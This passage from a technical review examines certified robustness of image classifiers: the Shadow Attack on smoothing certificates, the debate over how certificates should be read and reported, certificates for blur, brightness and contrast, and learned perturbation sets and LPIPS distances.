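Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered picture to obtain a large certificate from randomized smoothing. The certified radius grows as the network assigns more of these copies to the wrong label, ȳ. The attack therefore uses the same calculation that produces certificates for correctly labeled images.

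The table gives the average certified L2 radii. SmoothAdv is a form of smoothing whose base classifier also trains on adversarial examples.

| Defence and dataset | σ | Natural pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
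| SmoothAdv, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered pictures have larger radii on average across models and noise levels. Their results support this for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, where the altered pictures have clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a wider search might have found larger radii.

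Even on ImageNet, the radius is a poor way to detect altered pictures. At σ = 1, the radii of natural pictures have a standard deviation of 0.52. If they are roughly normally distributed, a system that rejected every picture with a radius below 0.64 would reject about a fifth of the natural pictures and still accept about half of the altered ones.

The same problem occurs with certificates that use neither L2 nor smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have deterministic certificates under a limit on how much each pixel can change. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the smaller networks gave a certified correct answer for 28% of natural images on average, and a certified wrong answer for 33% of altered ones.

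The evidence that the altered pictures look natural is weaker. It consists of examples printed in the paper, with no ratings from viewers.

### What each certificate proves

In one of the examples, noisy copies of a black swan picture are labeled "hook". Suppose the smoothed classifier labels the natural picture correctly with a certified radius R, and labels the altered one "hook" with a certified radius R′. The first certificate covers pictures within R of the original. The altered picture gets a different label, so it must lie outside that radius, and the certificate remains true. The second certificate is also true, because every picture within R′ of the altered one is labeled "hook".

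The two certified balls can't overlap, so the pictures are at least R + R′ apart. For one ImageNet picture, the radii were 0.13 before the attack and 0.24 after it, so if the first label was correct, the attack had to move the picture by at least 0.37. That is a very small distance, since shifting one full-height edge by a pixel moves a picture farther even when the two sides differ by only four brightness levels.

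Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that the nearest picture with a different predicted class isn't necessarily the nearest attack, because the picture being certified may itself be the attack. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and picks the same class with probability 0.75. The smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier is useless.

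Certified accuracy would show how poor this classifier is, since its score could not exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. But computing certified accuracy requires the true labels, which a system in use doesn't have, so it can report only the predicted class and the radius for a new picture.

*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that answers only when it can certify the picture it receives, and proves that no picture it answers is an adversarial example. (ℓₚ is a collective name for norms such as L2 and L∞.) The proof assumes that the attacker moved the original by at most ε. The original then lies inside the certified ball around the received picture, so both have the same predicted class and the attack did not change the prediction. The Shadow Attack moves the picture by more than ε, so it doesn't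 contradict the theorem. Even when the assumption holds, the network may have been wrong about the original.

### Do certificates mislead the people who use them?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Words like "guarantee" and "certified defence" can make a certified picture sound safe, and a company that believes this may see no need for other protection. They add that publishing certificates can help attackers, who learn where no adversarial example exists and can search elsewhere. They think only people with trusted access to the model should see the certificates.

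This argument concerns how people read certificates, but Cullen and colleagues offer no survey or experiment on that. They call for such studies and point to research on how explanations of privacy guarantees affect users' trust. The Shadow Attack does show that taking a certificate as a sign of a correct label is a mistake an attacker can exploit.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security, but think false confidence could cancel the benefit. Mangal and colleagues had already made a fuller case for limited guarantees. They regard robustness within a small norm ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, not a complete definition of safety. They also doubt that anyone can define "looks the same" precisely enough to prove things about it. If a second network measures similarity, an attacker can try to fool both networks at once.

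They also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the limit, if pictures with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and small changes never alter the true label.

The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than about how well readers will remember its assumptions. A limited guarantee is most useful where something enforces the limit. For instance, rounding every value in a 224×224 colour picture to a whole level makes a change with an L2 norm of at most 0.76, so a certificate of radius 1 covers every possible rounding error. But nothing enforces an L2 limit on a person who can submit any picture. Borji points out that such a person may not even need the change to be subtle, because often nobody is watching.

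### What a certificate report should state

Cullen and colleagues want certificates tied explicitly to a threat model, a perturbation size and a type of data. They also want the radius put in context, because a radius of 2 could include all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

*RRISE* (2026) describes the radius from randomized smoothing as holding with high probability, so a report needs to include σ, the number of noisy copies and the permitted error rate. It should also state that the certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the underlying network.

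Reporting two more figures would prevent the misreadings described here. One is the share of test pictures certified with a wrong label, which certified accuracy leaves out. The other is the L2 norm of a few harmless changes to the same pictures, such as a one-pixel shift.

In the 2019 smoothing result on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier (σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies per image) gave the correct label and a certificate of radius 1 for 37% of 500 test images. The images were 224×224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. It does not cover a one-pixel shift of a full-height edge whose sides differ by 10/255 or more.

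## Can robustness to blur and lighting be verified directly?

A uniform brightness change has a large L2 norm because it alters every pixel value, yet a single number describes it completely. A researcher can therefore limit that number instead of the distance between the two pictures. Such a number, which sets the strength of a change, is called a transformation parameter. Write T(x, α) for the picture x after a change of strength α, and S for the permitted range of strengths. The threat model becomes

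Δ(x) = { T(x, α) : α in S }

The pixel distances can be as large as these changes make them.

For brightness shifts between −0.4 and 0.4, Δ(x) is a straight line through x. On a 32×32 colour picture, its ends lie 0.4 × √3,072 ≈ 22 from x, or 44 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 certificate of radius 22 would be useless even if it could be proved. A picture whose values have a standard deviation of 0.3 is only about 17 from a blank grey picture of the same average brightness. The L2 ball around a picture of a cat would therefore contain blank grey pictures, many of which would also be in the ball around a picture of a lorry, so a classifier certified on both balls would have to give the cat and the lorry the same label. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) certified 87.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, because its certificate has to cover only the line.

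### Placing the change in front of the network

Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, adds layers in front of the trained network. These layers take the transformation parameter as input and output the altered picture. An existing verifier can then treat all the layers as one network whose only input is the parameter. For brightness, the first added layer stores the original picture as constants and adds the brightness change b to each value xᵢ. Clipping each result v to the range from 0 to 1 takes two ReLUs, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals 0 when v is negative, v when v is between 0 and 1, and 1 when v is above 1.

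Brückner and Lomuscio do the same for blur, sharpening and camera shake. They make every entry of the kernel a linear function of a strength z, so that K(z) = zA + B for two fixed grids of numbers A and B. Since convolution is linear,

x ∗ K(z) = z(x ∗ A) + x ∗ B

The program computes the two convolutions on the right once per image and uses the results as the weights and biases of a single linear layer with input z.

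Take the three-pixel horizontal blur. Its kernel is (0, 1, 0) for no blur and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for full blur, and the straight line between them is

K(z) = (z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3)

This gives A = (⅓, −⅔, ⅓) and B = (0, 1, 0). The blur's three weights add up to 1 for every z, as they should. The table applies the blur to four neighbouring pixels at an edge between 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
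|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ∗ B, the original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x ∗ A, the change per unit of z | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Half blur, z = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Full blur, z = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The layer outputs 0.2 + 0.2z for pixel 2 and 0.8 − 0.2z for pixel 3, so the two pixels change together with z. A box with the same ranges would also contain images in which pixel 2 has changed fully and pixel 3 hasn't changed at all, which this blur can't produce.

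The range of a single input is also easy to split. A verifier can cut the range of z into 1,024 pieces, each so narrow that few ReLUs switch on or off within it, which makes the linear bounds nearly exact. Halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would produce 2^3,072 cases. Running the network at 1,024 values of z would be simpler than splitting the range, but it would prove nothing about the values in between.

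### Verified shares by kernel size and strength

Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of these pictures for which they verified robustness to box blur, which averages over a square of pixels. The strength is the largest z allowed.

| Kernel size | Strength 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
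|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 92 | 90 | 86 | 74 | 64 |
| 5×5 | 92 | 84 | 70 | 48 | 44 |
| 7×7 | 92 | 84 | 76 | 44 | 28 |
| 9×9 | 92 | 86 | 74 | 44 | 20 |

These shares leave out the pictures the network gets wrong to begin with, so certified accuracy over the whole test set would be lower.

For every picture the verifier couldn't certify, it found a blur within the allowed range that changes the network's classification. Brückner and Lomuscio ran 6,000 such checks on this network, across all kernels and strengths, and none ended undecided. By comparison, the best L2 verifier left 29 of 200 pictures undecided on a much smaller network. The drop to 20% is therefore due to the network's lack of robustness rather than a limitation of the verifier. The test is also severe, since a nine-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

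Sharpening is easier to withstand. At full strength, the verified share was 92% for a 3×3 kernel and 80% for a 9×9 one. Results for camera shake, which averages pixels along a line, vary with the line's direction, a difference that a single limit on pixel distance would not reveal. On 45 test cases from three small MNIST networks, with a nine-pixel kernel at full strength, the verifier certified 80% for horizontal shake, 58% for vertical, and 36% and 29% for the two diagonals.

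An older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed aims to cover every kernel of a given size with entries between 0 and 1. It finds the lowest and highest value in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel vary freely between them. When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented it, it certified none of their test cases on any of four benchmarks, even with a 3×3 kernel.

The newer certificates are much narrower. A 9×9 box-blur certificate covers only mixtures of the sharp picture with its 9×9 blur. A 5×5 blur isn't such a mixture, so it needs its own certificate. Camera shake at any angle other than the one tested also needs its own certificate.

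### Voting over random brightness shifts

Li and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over altered copies of a picture. They draw random values of the transformation parameter instead of adding independent noise to every pixel. For brightness, they shift all the pixels in each copy by a single amount b, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.

If an attacker has already shifted the picture by α, the copies are shifted by α + b in total. The attack moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to α and does nothing else, which is the situation in the standard smoothing theorem, but in one dimension. If the base classifier chooses the winning class with probability p, that class keeps its majority as long as

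|α| < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.4, certifying a range of ±0.4 requires only that p exceed 0.84. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a shift of 0.4 on a 224×224 colour picture requires no larger a majority to certify, even though its L2 norm is 155 instead of 22.

The proof relies on two successive changes being equivalent to one change with a different parameter. Li and colleagues call such changes resolvable.

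### Why repeated Gaussian blurs work

A Gaussian blur uses a bell-shaped kernel whose width w is its standard deviation in pixels. The squared widths of successive blurs add, because convolving two Gaussian kernels gives the distribution of the sum of two independent Gaussian variables, and their variances add. Blurring with a width of 3 and then a width of 4 is the same as blurring once with a width of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

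Nobody can apply a negative amount of blur, so Li and colleagues draw the random squared widths from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If its mean is s, the certificate can be derived in a few lines. Suppose the attacker adds a squared width of α. The total squared width is now at least α, and each total above α is e^(α/s) times as likely as before. In the worst case, all of the base classifier's errors were at totals above α, so their probability grows from 1 − p to e^(α/s)(1 − p). The winning class keeps its majority while this is below one half, which gives

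α < s · ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

The next table gives the p needed for widths up to 6 pixels (α up to 36), calculated with this formula. The accuracies are Li and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Mean squared width s | p needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9996 | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.986 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 0.917 | 53.2% | 48.4% |

A small mean keeps most copies sharp, which helps clean accuracy, but certifying heavy blur then requires a nearly unanimous vote. Li and colleagues found that, at equal variance, the exponential distribution gave larger certified ranges on average than uniform noise or a Gaussian folded onto the positive numbers.

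### Changing brightness and contrast together

Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. If an attacker applies k and b, and the program then applies random amounts k′ and b′, the result is

e^(k′)(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′)

The contrast parameters add, but the attacker's contrast change also rescales the random brightness b′. If the attacker cuts contrast by 20% (e^k = 0.8), the brightness noise becomes 25% wider relative to the original picture. The attack changes the spread of the noise as well as its centre, so the shift argument no longer applies.

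The proof deals with the spread first. If p is 0.99, a 20% cut in contrast can lower it to no less than 0.961 by widening the noise, and a 20% increase can lower it to no less than 0.988. Call the reduced value p̃. The shift argument then works in two dimensions and certifies every pair of k and b for which

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃)

Here σ and τ are the standard deviations of the contrast and brightness noise, and all votes for other classes count as votes for one rival. If σ and τ are both 0.4, a vote share of 0.99 certifies the 20% contrast cut combined with any b up to about 0.84.

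### How many pictures the method certifies

Li and colleagues used 500 test pictures from each dataset and 100,000 random copies of each picture. Each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network when an attack program searches the same range.

| Change | Dataset | Range | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
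|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | CIFAR-10 | width up to 4 pixels | 63.6% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet | width up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | ±0.4 | 87.0% | 42.6% |
| Brightness | ImageNet | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | CIFAR-10 | ±0.4 and ±40% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| Brightness and contrast | ImageNet | ±0.4 and ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks correctly classify 88.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% of clean ImageNet images, so certifying robustness to brightness changes reduces accuracy only slightly. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 3. The largest brightness shift in the table has an L2 norm about 50 times that radius.

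Much of this robustness probably comes from training, since the base classifiers learn from pictures with the same kinds of random change. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) compares networks with and without the vote under gamma correction, which raises every value to a power γ and so changes the mid-tones but leaves black and white fixed. A network trained on random gamma changes was about as robust without the vote as with it, so the vote mainly added the proof of robustness.

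### Blurs that don't combine

A lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into a disc. Two such blurs in a row don't equal one larger blur of the same kind, because the resulting spot is brighter near the centre than near the rim. Similarly, a three-pixel box blur applied twice has the weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9, whereas the weights of any single box blur are all equal. For the same reason, two rotational blurs, which each average a picture over a range of angles, don't combine into one larger rotational blur.

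This invalidates the smoothing proof. If an attacker has defocused a picture, the program's randomly defocused copies of it have been defocused twice, and defocusing the original once can't reproduce them. The vote on the original therefore doesn't directly limit the vote on the attacked picture.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the blur. This surrogate has the form

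τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

F₁ encodes the blur strength θ, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two codes into a blurred picture. Changing the blur strength therefore shifts the sum, much as a brightness change shifts pixel values.

The match isn't perfect when the picture is already blurred, because F₂ then encodes a different picture. Hao and colleagues measure the mismatch, D, by comparing how fast the code of the attacked picture changes with the attack strength and how fast F₁ changes with θ. They cover it by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₂ to the code, on top of the random blur strengths with standard deviation σ₁. If all other votes count as one rival, the certified radius is

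R = Φ⁻¹(p) / M, with M = √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

where D is the largest mismatch over the permitted strengths. When D is zero, R is σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), as for brightness. For example, with σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the two terms under the root are equal and the radius shrinks by 29%. More noise in the code would restore most of the radius, but it would also make the picture harder to classify.

The surrogate only approximates the real blur, so Hao and colleagues prove that the true radius is at least R(1 − Aε), where ε is the surrogate's largest L2 error and A depends on the surrogate. Both D and ε are worst cases over a continuous range. The certificate is sound only if the program uses upper bounds on both, because the largest value found by a search may be smaller than the true maximum.

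The table gives CIFAR-10 results. Each blur's range is on its own scale, so the rows differ in difficulty. Hao and colleagues list no attack result for zoom blur.

| Blur | Largest parameter | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | width 4 | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Rotational | 10 | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| Defocus | 5 | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Zoom | 0.5 | 44.6% | – |

The result for Gaussian blur is slightly better than Li and colleagues' 63.6%. The figure for defocus blur is much lower because the classifier itself fails on strongly defocused pictures. Attacks succeed on all but 25.5% of the pictures, so a tighter proof could raise the figure by at most half a percentage point. An ordinary network does worse, withstanding the same attack on 16.6% of the pictures.

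On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy for defocus blur falls to 13.1%. Hao and colleagues didn't test ImageNet.

### Several changes at once

A photograph may be blurred, badly exposed and slightly shifted at the same time. Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast and translation still form a resolvable change when combined, but each new combination needs its own proof. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these separate proofs with a numerical procedure. It bounds how fast the winning class's share of the vote can change as the parameters change, then adds up this bound along a path from no change to the largest change. If the total is too small to remove that class's majority, every setting on the path is certified.

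Their results for ImageNet use 500 pictures and 1,000 random copies of each.

| Changes | Ranges | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% |
| Brightness, contrast | ±0.4; factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 62% |
| Brightness, translation | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% |
| Brightness, contrast, translation | ±0.2; factor 0.8 to 1.2; ±15 pixels | 6% |
| Brightness, contrast, translation, blur | ±0.1; factor 0.95 to 1.05; ±3 pixels; blur parameter 1 to 3 | 20% |

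Certified accuracy falls from 69% for brightness alone to 20% for all four changes, even though the four-way test allows much smaller brightness shifts. One combination of three changes did worse, at 6%, so the number of changes isn't the only cause. Korzh and colleagues explain that combining translation with wide contrast changes alters the copies so much that the correct class often gets less than half the vote, and their method needs a majority to certify a result.

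Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against the same four changes, with contrast and brightness changes of up to 20% and translations of up to 10 pixels, so part of the fall to 20% must come from the training or the method. The numerical procedure also adds error. Korzh and colleagues show that more samples reduce this error, but the usual confidence level for the vote doesn't account for it.

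### Clipping, rounding and the use of small L2 certificates

Li and colleagues' brightness certificates leave out clipping. Brightening an image by 0.4 pushes every pixel value above 0.6 past 1, the maximum an ordinary image file can store. The file stores 1 instead, so the certificate doesn't cover the saved picture. Clipping also breaks the proof, because darkening the clipped picture by 0.4 doesn't restore the lost highlights.

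Semantify-NN includes clipping, and its certificates are deterministic. On MNIST, it certified at most 74% of pictures for brightness changes of ±50% with contrast changes of ±5%. Li and colleagues certified 97.6% for changes of ±50% in both, but they were solving an easier mathematical problem.

Rounding causes a similar but smaller problem. Two gamma corrections in a row should equal a single correction whose power is the product of their powers. Muravev and Petiushko found that this no longer holds closely enough when values are rounded to whole levels out of 255, so they added an L2 certificate to account for the difference. For attacks with γ between 0.86 and 1.15 on CIFAR-10 pictures, an L2 radius of 0.18 covers the rounding error in 90% of cases. The proof has to treat the other 10% as lost votes, so a vote share of 0.99 counts as no more than 0.88. Certified accuracy dropped markedly,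 partly because of these lost votes and partly because every random gamma change now needed its own set of noisy copies.

L2 certificates can also be used to certify rotation, which isn't resolvable because rotating a picture requires interpolating between pixels. Li and colleagues rotate the picture to many sample angles, certify an L2 ball around each result, and calculate how much the picture can change in L2 distance between neighbouring angles. If the balls cover those changes, the certificate holds for every angle in the range. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees this way.

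The same approach could work for defocus blur, since it suits any change that alters pixel values continuously. Someone would have to derive a limit on the L2 distance between images at neighbouring blur strengths. The L2 radius would then need to cover only the change from one strength to the next.

### Lighting that varies across the picture

A certificate in transformation parameters covers only the named transformation. For example, a certificate for uniform brightness shifts of up to 102 levels doesn't cover a gradual change from 13 levels darker at the left border to 13 levels brighter at the right. It also doesn't cover the Shadow Attack's soft shading, which isn't uniform either.

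Real lighting is rarely uniform. A lamp brightens the surfaces that face it, and a shadow's outline depends on the objects in the scene. Some of these effects are easy to add as parameters, such as a gradual change in brightness from left to right. Each value becomes xᵢ + b + r·uᵢ, where uᵢ runs from −1 at the left border to 1 at the right. This is linear in b and r, so an added layer can compute it, and the parameters add when the change is repeated, as randomized smoothing requires. Brückner and Lomuscio also cite earlier work that verified networks against bias fields, the smooth variations in brightness common in MRI scans.

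More realistic models of lighting need more parameters. Splitting one parameter's range into 1,000 pieces gives 1,000 cases to verify, but doing this for three parameters gives a billion. A shadow of unknown shape could need dozens of parameters, so some researchers learn a small set of lighting parameters from photographs instead of writing the formula by hand.

Adding an L2 limit allows for small departures from the formula. Li and colleagues certified 70.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees with brightness changes of up to 10%. When they also allowed any further perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.05, the figure fell to 64.2%. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly across the picture, changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of a level.

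Training a network to handle specific image changes can also improve its accuracy under other changes, but without any guarantee. Li and colleagues took networks trained for combined blur, brightness, contrast and translation and tested them on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which also include fog, snow and frost. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix. On ImageNet-C it was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix.

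## Can distance be measured in a learned space instead of in pixels?

When lighting changes are too complicated for a hand-written formula, a network can learn coordinates for them from photographs. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a generative model that takes a picture and a list of numbers, called a latent code, and produces a relit or blurred version of the picture. It limits the L2 norm of the code and sets no limit on pixel distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) limits the L2 distance between the internal values, or features, that a network computes from the original and altered pictures.

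### Learning a range of changes from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter's training data are pairs, each with a picture x and a changed version x̃, such as the same room under another lamp. Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives both pictures and outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the code.
- The prior network receives only x and outputs a mean and a spread in the same form.
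- The generator g receives x and a code drawn at random from the encoder's distribution, and produces an approximation of x̃.

Training reduces the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior network's. Without the penalty, the codes of real changes could end up anywhere. With it, they gather around the mean m(x) that the prior network predicts, so a ball around m(x) can contain them. If s(x) is the prior network's spread, the threat model is

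Δ(x) = { g(m(x) + s(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Wong and Kolter prove that if the training loss is low enough, some code within a known radius reproduces x̃ to within a known error. They add that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limits of this result.

The model needs few examples for simple changes. On rotated, resized and shifted MNIST digits, one altered copy of each digit gave an approximation error of 0.10, compared with 0.11 for unlimited copies.

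### Lighting learned from photographs

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and held back 30 scenes for testing. No lighting counts as the original, so they trained on random pairs of photos of the same scene, with each photo reduced to 125×187 pixels. The latent code has 256 coordinates. They set the radius at 17, which covers the codes of all the lightings they used to choose it.

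Searching the ball for the closest match to each test photograph checks whether it contains real lighting. The average error was 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical difference of 20 levels out of 255 per value, or an L2 distance of about 20 over the whole image. A match can therefore look right even when its L2 distance from the photograph is about seven times the largest L2 budget commonly used on ImageNet.

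The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly. The last three columns show the results under the worst lighting an attack program found in the latent ball.

| Training pictures | Real photographs, varied lighting | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
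| Photographs under all lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random generated lightings | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst generated lightings | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

At radius 17, training on the worst-case generated lightings raised robust accuracy to 35.4%, from 27.1% with training on the original photographs. But the same generator supplied both the training pictures and the attacks, and the network trained this way scored 3.5 points lower on real photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that it is more robust to real changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter note that at radius 17 the generated pictures start to contain dark shadows that hide objects. A latent ball, like a pixel ball, can therefore be so large that it includes pictures nobody could label correctly.

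Randomized smoothing provided the certificates, with noise added to the code instead of the pixels. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, and 12.4% had a certificate at radius 7.35, which covers the codes of half the lightings.

The noise probably accounts for much of the low accuracy. With σ = 6.90 and 256 coordinates, the noise has a typical norm of 6.90 × 16 ≈ 110, more than six times the radius of the whole lighting set. Most votes therefore come from codes far outside the range of real lightings, where the generator has had little or no training.

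### Blur and weather on small pictures

Wong and Kolter also trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, all at the highest strength. The norm of the code varies with the type of corruption, so a ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur.

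Robustness in pixel space carried over only partly to the learned perturbation set. At a latent radius of 10.2, a network trained against pixel L2 changes kept 20.6% accuracy under attack, about twice the 10.1% of an ordinary network. One trained against the worst latent changes kept 55.6%, and its accuracy on clean pictures was also higher, at 94.6% against 90.8%. Wong and Kolter caution that a network should be expected to do best on the threat model it was trained for.

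Smoothing with latent noise of σ = 1.22 certified 66.1% of pictures at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at radius 3.9. With σ = 3.19, it certified 39.4% at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2. The paper also lists 86.7% at radius 2.7 for σ = 3.19. This may be a copying error, because it exactly equals the clean accuracy, which would mean that every correctly classified picture was certified at that radius.

A radius of 3.9 in the latent space covers most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression. In pixel space, the strongest defocus blur has an average L2 norm of 2.98, about six times the average radius that pixel smoothing certifies on clean CIFAR-10 images. The latent certificate can cover such blur because its ball excludes almost all other changes at that pixel distance.

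### Which pictures a latent certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to pictures that the generator can produce from codes inside the ball. If the training scenes contained no dappled shade under trees, these pictures may contain none either, and the certificate would then not cover it. Even for familiar lighting, the certificate covers the generator's approximation of a photograph, not the photograph itself. An additional L2 certificate in pixels could in principle cover the difference between the two, but it would need a radius of about 20 for the lighting set and about 4 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

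Smoothing adds a further condition. Suppose the camera produces a relit picture x′ = g(z′, x). The certificate concerns votes on g(z′ + noise, x), but a program that receives only x′ relights it again before taking votes. As with defocus blur, two successive changes generally don't equal a single one, so the two votes may differ.

A deterministic verifier could avoid the second problem by treating the generator and the classifier as one network with input u. Its certificate would then apply directly to the classifier's answer on every picture in Δ(x). Chiu and colleagues call Euclidean geometry the natural model for latent changes. With 256 coordinates, the corners of the box around the ball are only 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's edge, compared with 388 times for a large colour picture. The verifier would still have to carry its bounds through the generator's layers as well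 as the classifier's.

### How LPIPS compares features

A generator needs examples of the changes it should cover, but a feature distance can compare any two pictures of the same size, even if they differ in a way nobody anticipated. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs both pictures through an image classifier and compares the values its layers produce. Each layer produces a grid with several values, called channels, at each position. A channel roughly measures how strongly some pattern is present there.

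Let aₗₚ(x) be the list of channel values at position p of layer l, scaled to have length 1, and let Nₗ be the number of positions in that layer. The squared distance is

d(x, x′)² = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖₂²

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights wₗ make some channels count more than others. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements but found that the distance works well without them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore set every weight to 1, which makes LPIPS the ordinary L2 distance between two lists of features, φ(x) and φ(x′).

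The scaling step reduces the effect of lighting changes on the distance. Suppose a position has two channels with values 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. If an exposure change raises them to 3.3 and 4.4, the scaled values stay the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If a change in the pattern instead turns 3 and 4 into 4 and 3, the position adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. In a ReLU network without added constants, brightening every pixel by 10% would raise every internal value by 10%, and the LPIPS distance would be zero. Most networks have such constants, so scaling only partly cancels the brightening.

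### When people notice an attack

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the pictures were the same. Each pair consisted of a photograph from ImageNet-100 and either an adversarial version of it or an identical copy. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time.

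The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The table gives the percentage of answers in which participants said the pictures were different. The two LPIPS attacks measured distance using AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Attack and its three limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel, 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L2, norms 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
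| JPEG coefficients | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| Spatial warping | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| Recolouring | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| LPIPS, Perceptual PGD, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPIPS, Lagrangian attack, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14 | 27 | 45 |

When two pictures differed by an L2 norm of 2.4, close to the usual budget of 3, people called them different only slightly more often than they did identical pictures. A more concentrated change of the same norm could still stand out.

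Across attacks, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack. LPIPS computed with an untrained network, whose weights are random, also did better than pixel L2, so part of the advantage comes from how the network combines neighbouring pixels rather than from training.

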